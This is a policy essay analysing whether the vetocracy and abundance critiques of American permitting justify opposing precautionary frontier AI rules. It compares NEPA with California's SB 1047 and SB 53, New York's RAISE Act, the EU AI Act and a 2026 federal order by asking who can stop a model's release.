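# Whether the vetocracy critique implies opposition to precautionary AI regulation

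## What the vetocracy critique says and which AI rules it is turned against

Vetocracy is the political scientist Francis Fukuyama's word for a political system in which so many actors can block decisions that little gets done. He applies it chiefly to the United States. Writers in the abundance movement, which wants government to remove obstacles to building and inventing, use much the same diagnosis to explain why the country has too few homes, railways and power lines. Some of the movement's adherents now use the argument against proposals to regulate frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These proposals are precautionary, meaning they would impose duties on developers before anyone has shown that a model does harm. The vetocracy critique contains several arguments, and whether it extends from housing and infrastructure to precautionary AI rules depends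 on which argument is meant.

### From Fukuyama to *Abundance*

Fukuyama's *The Decay of American Political Institutions* (The American Interest, 2013) defines vetocracy as the process by which American checks and balances make it extremely difficult for electoral majorities to decide anything. The President, the Senate, the courts and the states can each stop or delay a decision, and each stage at which they can do so is a veto point. Britain has far fewer veto points. British Treasury officials draw up the budget on ministers' instructions, and the House of Commons accepts or rejects it in a single vote, usually within a week or two. An American budget spends months in congressional committees, and lobbyists can try to influence each committee.

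The Constitution has always divided power, so that division alone cannot explain a recent decline. In *Too Much Law and Too Little Infrastructure* (The American Interest, 2016), Fukuyama also blames parties whose views no longer overlap and a mass of well-funded interest groups. He describes a spiral in which Americans' distrust of government leads Congress to constrain agencies with detailed rules. The agencies then become slow and expensive, which the public takes as proof that its distrust was justified.

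His critique does not lead him to call for less regulation as such. In the 2013 essay he rejects simply eliminating rules and closing agencies, because private markets will not secure ends such as civil rights and environmental protection. One of his examples shows that veto points can block a regulation as readily as a railway. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress could have capped the size of banks, which he thinks would have been the simplest and most effective response. Instead it passed hundreds of pages of more complicated law, and he sees the influence of bank lobbyists in that result.

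Derek Thompson, then a staff writer at The Atlantic, first wrote about an abundance agenda in 2022, mainly with medical supplies, housing and energy in mind, as he told Publishers Weekly in *A Path Forward for Liberals*. In 2025, he and the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein expanded the idea into a book, *Abundance*. Its thesis is that Americans must "build and invent more of what we need". *Abundance* argues that rules written for the problems of the 1970s now obstruct the housing and clean energy that would help with the problems of the 2020s. Its main example of failure is California's high-speed railway. According to a summary of the book by EESI, an environmental policy institute, the state expected to spend $33 billion and finish the first phases by 2020; it now plans to open a shorter line in 2033, and the estimate for the full route between Los Angeles and San Francisco has reached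 $106 billion.

Their leading case of success is Operation Warp Speed, the federal programme that paid for Covid-19 vaccines, sped up their approval and bought the doses. Because that success depended on extensive government action, the book should not be read as a plea for a smaller state. It is also not a policy manual, and Commonweal quotes them as offering "a new set of questions" about what is scarce and what is hard to build. In *An Abundance Reading List*, Fukuyama said he agreed entirely with the book and linked it to his own term, "vetocracy". The movement has since had some legislative success. An article in Breakthrough Journal, whose author helps to organise the movement's annual conference, counts hundreds of state housing and energy-permitting bills passed in two years.

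### One project under NEPA

Fukuyama names the reporting requirements of the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), in force since 1970, as the main channel of vetocracy in infrastructure. NEPA requires a federal agency to study the environmental effects of a proposed action and publish the study before acting, but it does not forbid actions that harm the environment.

Local officials have talked for decades about replacing the Brent Spence Bridge, which crosses the Ohio River between Cincinnati and Covington, Kentucky. Such a project starts with choosing a lead agency, which can take months. That agency then judges how large the environmental effects will be. It must write an environmental impact statement if they are significant, or a shorter environmental assessment if they are not. Fukuyama, using figures from 2014, put the typical time at six years for a statement and nine to eighteen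 months for an assessment. But the assessment for raising the Bayonne Bridge, between New Jersey and Staten Island, took five years and filled 10,000 pages. Other agencies comment during the review, often one after another, and may force a rewrite if the draft leaves out their views.

The Brent Spence project completed this stage in 2012. It then lacked money, so NEPA does not account for all of the delay. In January 2023, President Biden promised to pay for the bridge from his infrastructure law, but the agencies had to redo the environmental analysis, and the project did not get its permit until May 2024. American Affairs reports that opponents sued under NEPA shortly afterwards.

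Plaintiffs in such a lawsuit have to argue that the agency followed the procedure badly, for example by overlooking an effect or an alternative, because the Supreme Court has ruled out challenges that the bridge itself is a bad idea. An agency that loses usually has to repair its study, so the plaintiffs gain only time. Few federal decisions end up in court, but agencies still write their documents with a judge in mind, and Fukuyama thinks this does more damage than the judgments do.

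The Port of Oakland shows how long repeated lawsuits can delay a project. In the 1970s, the port planned to deepen its harbour for larger container ships. Opponents challenged one plan after another for disposing of the toxic sediment, and each new plan added delay and expense. The final plan came in 1994 and cost many times the original estimate. Congress has more recently set page limits and deadlines for NEPA documents, but Reason notes that these reforms did not address the litigation that follows a review.

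Environmental review doesn't have to work this way. About 180 countries and jurisdictions require it by law, according to Vice's *Why Doesn't America Build Things*, and some of them build quickly and cheaply. In Germany, according to the account Fukuyama cites, a single authority typically completes its review in around six months, and opponents then have one month to sue on narrow grounds. The public comments earlier, while planners are still developing the project. The comparison suggests that the problem is the American design of review more than review itself.

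### Five complaints

A writer who invokes vetocracy may be making any of five complaints, and one of them can apply to an AI rule even if the other four don't.

Fukuyama himself objects to the number of veto points. In The American Interest in 2016, he endorsed the observation that no individual safeguard is objectionable by itself, and that the problem is how many there are and how they interact. He cites Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky's study of a federal jobs project at Oakland's airport, where several dozen agencies had to sign off, mostly in sequence. Under the best circumstances, the approvals alone would have taken four and a half years. Applying this complaint to AI requires counting the bodies that must agree before a developer may proceed.

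A different complaint is that procedure has displaced results. Klein and Thompson write, in a passage that Yang quotes, that government must justify itself "not through the rules it follows but through the outcomes it delivers". The law professor Nicholas Bagley uses the term "procedure fetish" for the opposing belief that more procedure makes government more legitimate and less open to capture. This criticism would apply to an AI rule that a developer could satisfy with paperwork without making a dangerous model any safer, but the remedy might be a stricter rule.

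The critique also objects to enforcement by lawsuit, which the political scientist Robert Kagan named adversarial legalism. Liscow (2025), in *Reforming Permitting to Build Infrastructure*, cites estimates that urban transit costs three times as much to build in the United States as in other rich and middle-income countries. He would move public participation to the planning stage. Conversable Economist's *Re-interpreting US Law for Environmental Permitting* (2025) reproduces a passage in which he finds little that is democratic in "a small handful of people using the courts" to hold up projects after thorough review. This complaint has little force against an AI law that gives private parties no right to sue.

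Klein's phrase "everything-bagel" lawmaking refers to loading one law or project with so many separate goals that it fails at the main one. The usual example is the federal semiconductor subsidy programme. The Washington Examiner's *Abundance versus “everything bagel” liberalism* lists among the programme's conditions an environmental questionnaire, an "equity strategy" and plans to include women, minorities, veterans and small businesses. An AI safety bill could also be overloaded with goals, but safety review does not in itself cause this.

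The last complaint is weak state capacity, meaning that government lacks the staff, skill, money, information or authority to do what it has decided to do. Niehaus (2025), in *From Vetocracy to Capacity*, found that American transport agencies had lost their own experts and come to depend on consultants. Fukuyama also argues that reducing veto points will not be enough unless the state becomes more competent. This part of the critique is an argument for more government. *Radical Optionality* recommends a closely matching strategy for AI, which is to avoid overregulation in the short term while government builds the knowledge and authority to regulate well if the need becomes clear.

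### The kinds of AI rule

"AI regulation" covers measures ranging from a filing duty to a ban. The essay *AI Regulation* identifies four dominant American proposals (disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing) and warns that a proposal may not match the harm it is meant to address. Rules also differ in what they regulate. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, describe a debate over whether to regulate models or uses, and themselves propose regulating the large developers. The table orders the main kinds of precautionary rule roughly by strictness.

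| Kind of rule | What the developer must do | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publish or file information, such as a safety plan | Nobody |
| Incident reporting | Notify an authority after a serious failure | Nobody |
| Pre-deployment testing | Evaluate the model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before release | Nobody, unless the law makes release depend on the result |
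| Audit | Let an outsider check its conduct and claims | Nobody, unless the law requires a favourable report first |
| Approval requirement, including licensing | Wait for an authority's permission to train or release | The authority |
| Pause | Halt a class of training or releases for a time or until a condition holds | The lawmaker in advance, and then whoever decides when the pause ends |
| Prohibition | Never build or release a given kind of system | The lawmaker in advance |

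A stricter rule does not necessarily create more veto points. A prohibition is the strictest rule in the table, but it creates no stage at which an official or a neighbour decides case by case, because the legislature has already decided. Legislatures in a vetocracy find such decisions hard to make. The approval requirement fits Fukuyama's description best. Testing and audits are ambiguous, because a single clause can turn either into an approval requirement. The American executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for developers to share models with federal evaluators. According to the Hoover Institution, the order excluded such a clause by expressly ruling out any reading that would authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance.

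### The inference and where it can fail

Objections to AI licensing are older than the book *Abundance*. R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”* set out a case against it in 2023. What the book supplied was a general theory of why such rules go wrong. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier applied it to AI bills in the Yale Journal on Regulation, starting from the claim that added procedural requirements rarely work as intended and often become tools for obstruction or delay. In August 2026 Pethokoukis, in *AI frontier models as America's new frontier*, told his "pro-growth/progress/abundance" readers that the AI safety establishment was "already printing the permission slips". Set out in steps, the reasoning is this:

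1. Accumulated veto points make outcomes worse.
2. Precautionary AI rules add veto points.
3. Therefore precautionary AI rules make outcomes worse.

The second premise is false for some rules. The Institute for Law & AI defends two state measures on this ground: SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, and New York's RAISE Act. It argues that both, as drafted, required companies to publish a safety plan and act reasonably about the risk of large-scale disasters, left the choice of precautions to the companies, and barred private lawsuits. The comparison with NEPA litigation therefore fails. Such rules could still cause delay, because someone must eventually judge what was reasonable, and a cautious developer may hold back a release for fear of that judgment, much as agencies pad their studies in case a court reviews them.

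A rule may also add a veto that is worth having. Highway builders in the 1950s bulldozed city neighbourhoods with little consultation. According to the Niskanen Center's *The Law and Economics of Permitting*, NEPA largely ended this practice but made construction chronically slower. Anyone who thinks such a tradeoff is sometimes worthwhile accepts that the first premise describes a tendency with exceptions. The argument then depends on how false approval (letting through something harmful) compares with false rejection (blocking or delaying something beneficial), and on whether the harm from a bad release would be irreversible.

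Finally, the critics may never have objected to every veto. Fukuyama objects to the accumulation of vetoes, and adding a first check to a field with few others differs from adding a fortieth. His definition also concerns the power to stop *government* from acting, whereas most AI rules restrain private companies, though Klein and Thompson extend the complaint to private building. Even writers hostile to AI regulation leave room for some control. From the New World's *Towards a Sane Compromise on AI Part 3* likens AI auditing laws to NEPA but recommends that regulators act at a single point, just before a product reaches users. Frazier (2025), in *How Applying Abundance Thinking to AI Could Help Humanity Flourish*, asks which mix of procedural checks would serve human flourishing, which presupposes some checks. The New Atlantis' *We Don't Need This Much Permitting* argues that whether projects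 obey the law matters much more than what they promise in advance. On that view, regulators may audit a developer's conduct but should not require a licence beforehand.

The best reply on behalf of the inference is that vetoes grow. NEPA's text nowhere suggests a role for judges, according to the lawyer Philip Howard, whom Reason quotes; a presidential order and a long chain of court decisions built that role afterwards. A modest testing duty could follow the same path. But this is a prediction about a particular statute, and its wording on lawsuits, deadlines and the regulator's powers makes the prediction more or less likely. Seven questions bring out what matters in a given AI rule:

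- Who can stop or delay a model under the rule, and who could do so already?
- Does its procedure bind the regulator or the developer?
- If release requires approval, what will wrongful delays cost, and what will wrongful approvals cost?
- Who may sue, and can a lawsuit halt a release or only punish a violation?
- How many purposes does the rule serve?
- Is the harm it guards against irreversible, and likely enough to justify stopping first?
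- Does government have the people, information and authority to carry out the review?

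## Who can stop an AI model under existing rules

A rule creates a veto point for AI only if it lets a person or body stop a developer from training, using or releasing a model. California's and New York's frontier AI laws give no official that power, and neither does the federal order of June 2026 on reviewing models before release. The European Union's AI Act gives that power to the European Commission. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have given it to a judge, acting at the request of the state's Attorney General.

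### Reading a rule for its veto points

The name of a rule is a poor guide to whether it can stop a model, because "safety review" can mean anything from a report on a website to a licence. The details that matter are who can block a model, at what stage, for how long, on what evidence, and who can overrule the decision. The stage matters because a developer trains a model first, often uses it internally (to write its own software, for example), and only later releases it to customers. A rule that covers only release doesn't restrict training or internal use.

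SB 53, the law California passed in 2025, requires a developer to publish a report "before, or concurrently with" deploying a new model. A developer can comply by releasing the report and the model at the same time, so nobody has a chance to object before the release. An approval requirement would need a clause that keeps the model off the market until an authority agrees, and no measure in the table below has one.

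The remedy for breaking a rule matters as much as the rule itself. If the only penalty for breaking a ban is a fine, a rich developer can treat it as a business cost and carry on. An injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, doesn't let the developer pay to continue.

The effect of official inaction also depends on the type of rule. If a model needs approval before release, an overworked agency blocks it by not answering. If officials can only order a developer to stop, the model stays available until they act, so understaffing favours the developer. Much of the delay that abundance writers complain of in construction comes from permits, because a project can't go ahead until the agency approves it.

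| Measure and status in December 2026 | Who can stop a model | At what stage | For how long | On what showing | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (vetoed 2024) | A court, if the Attorney General sues | Training, internal use or release | Until the court lifts its order | A violation, such as release despite an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm | A higher court |
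| SB 53, California (in force) | Nobody | None | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| RAISE Act as amended, New York (takes effect 1 January 2027) | Nobody, though a developer may not operate without filing a statement and paying a fee | All stages | Until the developer files and pays | A missing statement or unpaid fee | The developer can cure the fault itself |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models (Commission powers since August 2026) | The European Commission | Once the model is on the EU market | No fixed limit | That the measure is "necessary and appropriate" | The EU's courts |
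| Executive Order 14409, United States (in effect, framework unpublished) | Nobody | Before release | Up to 30 days, if the developer agrees | The model's cyber abilities pass a classified threshold | The developer can decline to take part |

California's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (SB 1047, 2024) covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train. Before training a model, the developer had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down, and adopt a written safety protocol. Before releasing the model or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, the developer had to assess whether it could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. The bill forbade such use or release if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

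The developer would have made that judgment first, without asking anyone's permission, and could have filed its first compliance statement up to 30 days after release. The bill would also have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve regulations, including updates to the definition of a covered model, but not individual models. To stop a model, the Attorney General could have asked a court for an injunction under the bill's enforcement clause. The judge would then have weighed, among other things, how the developer's safety protocol compared with those of its competitors. In Fukuyama's terms, this is one veto point, and an official could have used it only by going to court.

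SB 53 places most of its duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025). These developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and must send the state summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. The state may seek a civil penalty for violations. The law mentions injunctions only to protect employees from retaliation for reporting a danger.

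SB 53 comes closest to creating a veto when it holds a developer to its own framework. If the framework rules out releasing a model above some level of risk, the developer breaks the law by releasing it anyway. But the developer chooses that level, and it may change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. SB 53 also removes possible veto points by overriding any local ordinance adopted since January 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. A city council therefore cannot add the kind of review that local bodies often impose on housing.

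**The RAISE Act.** Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the amended version in March 2026. The original prohibited deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the amendment removed this prohibition and the annual independent audit requirement, and copied most of its new duties from SB 53. An earlier print of the bill, published by the New York State Senate, also let the Attorney General seek an injunction, but the enforcement section of the amended text provides only for civil penalties.

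A new clause in the amended text from the New York State Senate requires registration, though it looks more like a licence than anything in SB 53. No large frontier developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file and payment of its share of the regulator's costs. The statement names the company, its main owners and its contacts. Nothing in the clause lets the regulator refuse a complete statement because it thinks the model is dangerous. Operating without a statement costs $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company covered. The act leaves other law in place, and a court might still stop a model on some other ground.

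The EU AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training data and adopt a copyright policy. Providers must also prepare technical documentation, unless their model is free and open-source and poses no "systemic risk". The Act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, pose such a risk. Their providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that they will. They must also test the models, reduce the risks they find, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents, but they do not need the Commission's approval before release.

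Once a model is on the market, the Commission can demand documents from its provider. It can also evaluate the model itself if the documents are insufficient or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. Under Article 93, it can then request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and it may fine a provider that refuses. The Commission needs a "serious and substantiated concern" before it can request measures to reduce a systemic risk, but a request for withdrawal need only be necessary and appropriate. The Commission has had these enforcement powers since 2 August 2026, though providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

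This power to stop a model is the only one in the table that is now law. It differs from the vetoes over an American infrastructure project because a single body holds it and the model stays on sale until that body acts.

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), set up a voluntary review of models with advanced cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access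 to frontier models*.

Developers can formally ignore all this, but the review may still affect when models come out. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) advises developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the 30 days. Outsiders also cannot check how voluntary the arrangement is. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House met its August deadline for writing the framework but would not disclose who had seen it or when companies would use it. The framework was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026) called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*.

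That description would be right if a developer that refused review, or released a model against officials' wishes, could expect to suffer for it elsewhere. The order itself sets no penalty for doing either. The suspension of Anthropic's models in 2026 raises the separate question of whether federal officials have other means of stopping a model.

A later federal measure, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, adds duties but gives no one a veto over AI models. Six companies signed it in September 2026, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a single page of voluntary commitments. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that in December the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards in place a month later.

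### Newsom's reasons for the veto

Newsom (2024) barely draws on the case against red tape in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, although opponents of AI regulation sometimes treat the bill's defeat as a victory for that case. He objects first that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argues that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and that the public would then have a "false sense of security". He also complains that the bill applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions without considering where people use a model, or whether it makes critical decisions or handles sensitive data. He wanted rules that were based on evidence about how AI systems and their abilities are developing, and that could keep pace with the technology.

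None of these is a vetocracy argument. In the message, Newsom does not complain of permits, lawsuits, delay or the number of bodies involved. He mentions the risk of curtailing innovation, but that objection concerns a rule's effects and could apply to a rule with no veto points. His objection about small models even points towards wider regulation. He also accepts the case for precaution, writing that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe".

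However, a veto message is a public justification, and the bills a governor later signs are also evidence of his reasons. Newsom approved SB 53 exactly a year after rejecting SB 1047. The new law kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and put its heaviest duties on companies with large revenues, so it is open to the same objection about small models. It dropped SB 1047's ban on risky releases, the safeguards it required before training, its compulsory audits and the Attorney General's power to seek an injunction against a developer for breaking its safety duties. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi summed up the vetoed bill's safeguards as mostly having a policy, publishing it and following it, and SB 53 keeps those requirements. The state's power to stop a model seems to have mattered more to the outcome than Newsom admitted in his message, though the bills differ in other ways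 and he never gave this as his reason.

Citing SB 1047 in support of the vetocracy critique is somewhat ironic, because both houses of the legislature passed the bill and one official vetoed it.

### Whether disclosure hardens into a veto

Even if SB 53 and the RAISE Act stop nobody, a critic can object that NEPA's reporting duty did not look like a veto either until opponents began delaying projects by suing over the reports. A law that now requires a risk assessment from an AI developer might in twenty years let someone block a model because the assessment was not thorough enough.

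The comparison depends on how NEPA's reporting duty became a means of delay. This happened because outsiders could sue and courts could cancel an approval the builder legally needed. NEPA binds federal agencies, and American administrative law generally lets people harmed by an agency's decision challenge it in court. A judge who found an environmental study inadequate could set aside the approval that rested on it.

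Under SB 53, only the Attorney General can sue a developer over its framework or reports. The state never approves a model, so a judge who found a report inadequate would have no approval to set aside. The RAISE Act states that it creates no private right of action. Courts would have to find a way around the wording of these two laws before they could repeat the history of NEPA.

This answers the objection only for courts. Regulators can also make a duty stricter. New York's new office within the Department of Financial Services can add reporting and publication requirements, and it decides what information the compulsory disclosure statement must contain. If it required a detailed safety case and treated an unconvincing one as a failure to file, the filing duty would work much like a licence. The clause is worth watching, although this reading would stretch its language about names and addresses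 a long way, and the small daily penalty would give the office little leverage. California's law gives the state much less room, because its Department of Technology can recommend new definitions to the legislature but cannot impose them.

Legislatures can also amend the laws, and some New York legislators are already trying to. *Senate Bill S10456* would set minimum standards for developers' frameworks, and another New York State Senate bill provides for third parties to verify that developers follow them. Neither amounts to a veto, but minimum standards would require a company's plan to be good enough, rather than only requiring the company to have one. An approval requirement would also depend on deciding what counts as good enough.

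Voluntary measures can become effectively mandatory without any change in the law. An industry source quoted by CPO Magazine says that voluntary cybersecurity frameworks "gain teeth" once customers, insurers, auditors and government buyers expect them. The federal review could follow the same pattern, and Skadden thinks it could provide a foundation for more substantial oversight. This route is the hardest to prevent through careful drafting because it requires no vote or new rule.

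So far, American AI rules have mostly moved toward weaker restrictions. California and New York both first proposed banning unreasonably risky releases but ended up requiring disclosure instead, and the federal review period was cut from 90 days to 30 before the order was signed. The White House is also urging Congress to override state AI laws. But this record covers little more than two years, and a serious accident could quickly reverse the trend, so it is weak evidence about what the same laws will require in 2040.

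The strength of the critique also depends on how a veto is created. If a future legislature votes to let an official block dangerous models, that may be a mistake, but an elected majority will have chosen it and can repeal it. Fukuyama's complaint about thwarted majorities applies more strongly when courts or officials turn a reporting duty into a veto that the legislature never chose.

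## Whether a procedure binds the regulator or the developer

AI laws can require developers to follow procedures, such as writing a risk assessment or hiring an auditor, which add to the cost of building AI. They can also require the regulator to follow procedures, such as consulting the public or publishing reasons before it acts, which usually make AI harder to restrict. Much of the abundance movement's hostility to procedure comes from an article about regulators, but opponents of AI rules make a similar case against duties on developers.

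### Bagley's argument

Bagley (2019) starts *The Procedure Fetish* with a puzzle. Republicans in Congress were trying to weaken regulation by adding steps that agencies must complete before they regulate. One bill would have required oral hearings with cross-examination for the most important rules. Democrats warned that this would stop agencies from protecting the public, yet they made little effort to remove existing steps. According to the Niskanen Center, Klein and other abundance liberals have since embraced Bagley's argument.

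Each procedure takes staff time, and a few overstretched managers oversee most of them, so even small steps create queues. Delay gives opponents time to lobby or wait for an election. Some procedures also give outsiders a veto. About one in three court challenges to agency decisions succeeds on some ground. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a White House office with about four dozen staff when Bagley wrote, must approve every significant rule from the agencies it oversees.

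An agency that does nothing avoids most procedural requirements. Courts rarely order agencies to act, and an agency can quietly stop enforcing a rule without consulting anyone. Bagley concludes that procedure favours inaction over action and deregulation over regulation. He lists AI among the new risks that a government working this way will be too slow to address.

Lawyers usually defend these procedures by saying they make agencies legitimate. One version of this defense is that careful procedure makes up for agencies combining powers that the Constitution divides. Bagley replies that agencies have combined these powers since the first Congress, and that if this were unconstitutional, no amount of procedure would fix it.

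The other version is that the public trusts agencies that follow strict procedures. Bagley counters that some trusted institutions follow few of them. The Federal Reserve sets interest rates without inviting public comment, yet 63% of Americans viewed it favourably in 2018 and only 19% unfavourably. The armed forces are exempt from much of administrative law, and public confidence in them is consistently high. Fifty years of added procedure have also not won over opponents of federal agencies.

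These examples show that an institution can earn trust without much procedure. They are weaker evidence about a new AI agency, which would have no record of results to earn it. Bagley also accepts that formal procedure may increase trust when an individual's rights are at stake.

Defenders of procedure also say it prevents capture, in which small, well-organised groups bend an agency's decisions at the public's expense. But using a procedure takes money and expertise, which those groups have. Bagley cites a study of forty federal rules in which businesses submitted nine times as many comments as public interest groups. In another study, of ninety rules on toxic air pollution, industry submitted 81% of the comments and public interest groups 4%. In Bagley's own rough count of 106 court cases about agency rules, companies or their trade associations had brought 66. Courts also can do little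 about an agency that serves an industry by failing to regulate it.

The same evidence suggests that cutting formal procedure would not be enough to prevent capture. In the air pollution study, the imbalance was worst at the least formal stage. Before the agency formally proposed its rules, industry had 170 times as many contacts with it as public interest groups did. Bagley discusses remedies that would replace some procedures with better ones, such as subsidising public interest groups and limiting how much material anyone may submit.

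He concludes that lawmakers should be suspicious of new procedures and should cut back old ones that do more harm than good. He admits that good evidence about the effects of most procedures is lacking. Kovacs (2019), in *Progressive Textualism in Administrative Law*, objects that he doesn't say where reformers should look for the procedures that bind agencies now. She points them to the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, whose text requires much less of agencies than courts later demanded.

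For AI, Bagley's argument favours a regulator that can write rules, demand information and change course quickly. It doesn't settle how strict the rules should be, and such an agency could also deregulate quickly. But citing "the procedure fetish" against giving an AI agency more power reverses Bagley's argument.

### How fast an AI agency could make rules

Suppose Congress told a federal agency to decide which tests a frontier model must pass. The agency would draft a rule and, if OIRA's review applied, send it to the White House, where reviews are nominally limited to 90 days but often take longer. Then, in a process known as notice and comment, it would publish the proposal with its evidence, invite comments, and answer every comment that a court might later consider important. After a second White House review, a major rule must wait 60 days before taking effect, and companies can often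 sue before the agency enforces it.

The 60-day wait alone is about as long as the gap between two recent releases by the AI developer Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *You might not be able to use Anthropic’s Fable 5. Here’s why*, Anthropic gave a closed group access to Mythos Preview in April 2026 and released Fable 5, a model with similar abilities, to the public two months later.

Consultation can also make it risky for an agency to change its mind. A final rule must be a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal, or a court may make the agency start again. If an AI agency proposed to define frontier models by computing power and commenters persuaded it to use the developer's revenue instead, someone could sue because the public had no chance to comment on revenue.

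Bagley describes a similar case involving a water pollution rule. In 2001 and 2006 the Supreme Court rejected two agencies' broad reading of which waters federal law protects. The agencies then proposed a loose standard for nearby wetlands and asked whether fixed distances would be better. They received more than a million comments on the whole proposal. The most common request about nearby waters was for a clear rule, so in 2015 the agencies adopted fixed distances. Several states sued, including some that had asked for fixed distances, and an appeals court blocked the rule nationwide. In 2018, after more lawsuits, the new rule applied in about half the states and older rules applied in the rest.

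This case is unusually bad, and scholars disagree about how typical such delay is. Jason and Susan Yackee counted federal regulations over several decades and found that agencies issued many fairly quickly. Bagley answers that the concern is economically important rules, and that agencies may issue many weak rules because strong ones are too hard to defend. A testing rule for frontier AI would probably be important enough to attract lawsuits.

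Procedure can also protect a rule that already exists. When the Trump administration suspended the water rule, a court held the suspension unlawful because the agencies had skipped notice and comment. An AI safety rule would have the same protection against sudden repeal, though not against an agency that stopped enforcing it. Congress can avoid some of the delay by writing the developer's duties into the statute, as California did in SB 53, but must then pass another law whenever they go out of date.

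### Frazier's argument against duties on developers

Frazier, in *From Paralysis to Progress*, applies the abundance critique to the companies that AI laws regulate. He argues that the people with the most at stake dominate any complicated procedure. At a zoning hearing, homeowners turn up to oppose new housing, while the people who would have lived in it are absent. Procedure can also use up the resources meant for the goal it serves, and the prospect of delay can stop a project from starting. He sees the same pattern in the audits required by New York's original RAISE Act, the reporting duties in Colorado's AI Act and a proposed AI oversight body in Vermont. He wants lawmakers to presume that such requirements will together cause "procedure-induced paralysis", even though each might look harmless alone.

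Bagley's article supports this somewhat, noting that individually reasonable regulations can together frustrate an industry, just as procedures frustrate an agency. The comparison with zoning is weaker. Homeowners can obstruct housing because a public body must decide whether to allow it and must hear them first. An audit or a report to the state does not give a developer's neighbours and rivals a hearing.

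Organised interests could still benefit if, as Frazier expects, small companies abandon projects, move elsewhere or sell themselves to larger companies that can afford lawyers. This is a serious objection to a law that covers small developers, but a weak one to SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, which place their heaviest duties on very large companies. Frazier also offers no measured example of an AI project lost to such a law. He says the full loss from missed innovations will remain unknown, which makes his presumption hard to disprove.

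Frazier's alternative is for lawmakers to define measurable outcomes, such as a level of safety, and let developers decide how to reach them. This is closer to the vetoed SB 1047, which would have banned unreasonably risky releases, than to SB 53, though "unreasonable risk" is hardly a precise measure. When the potential harm is a catastrophe, a regulator can't wait to observe the outcome and has to rely on tests and assessments made beforehand, which brings back some of the procedure that Frazier wants to remove.

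In *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI*, Frazier also proposes safeguards against bad AI laws. A sunset clause would make a law expire unless the legislature renews it, and a sunrise clause would keep a law from taking effect until the regulator shows it can enforce the law. He also wants regular reviews of existing laws, though he concedes that an earlier round of more than 1,300 federal reviews led to few changes.

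Sunrise clauses would avoid a repeat of California's experience with its privacy agency, which missed its deadlines for writing rules. But a sunrise clause is also a procedure that binds the state. A legislature that disliked an AI law could underfund the regulator to keep the law from ever taking effect, which is the kind of obstruction Bagley criticizes.

### What an impact assessment is worth

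The impact assessment is a good test of these arguments because it is purely procedural. The developer writes down what a system is for, what harm it could do and what precautions it will take. Unless the law requires more, the assessment does not limit what the developer does next.

There is little evidence on what such assessments cost AI developers. Frazier puts the cost of complying with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, at about $16 million for a Fortune 500 company and $3 million for a medium-sized business, which is a much larger share of the smaller company's budget. These figures cover the whole law, so they are a poor guide to the cost of one document. Frazier also notes that environmental impact statements take an average of three years for some projects, but a developer has less reason to pad an assessment that no court will review.

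The developer knows more about its model than anyone else, so a regulator could learn a great deal from a frank assessment. But the developer also wants to release the model, which gives it a reason to find the risk acceptable. Experience from other fields is mixed, though Bagley cites research showing that NEPA's impact statements led federal agencies to take environmental harm more seriously, so having to write an assessment can change what the writer does.

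Privacy law is a more discouraging case. *Against Procedural Fetishism in the Automated State* (Bednarz and Zalnieriute, 2023) cites Ezra Waldman's research on how companies turned privacy duties into checklists, training courses and job titles that judges then accepted as proof of compliance. It also reports that none of 26 studies of the GDPR and American privacy laws found any meaningful effect on people's privacy.

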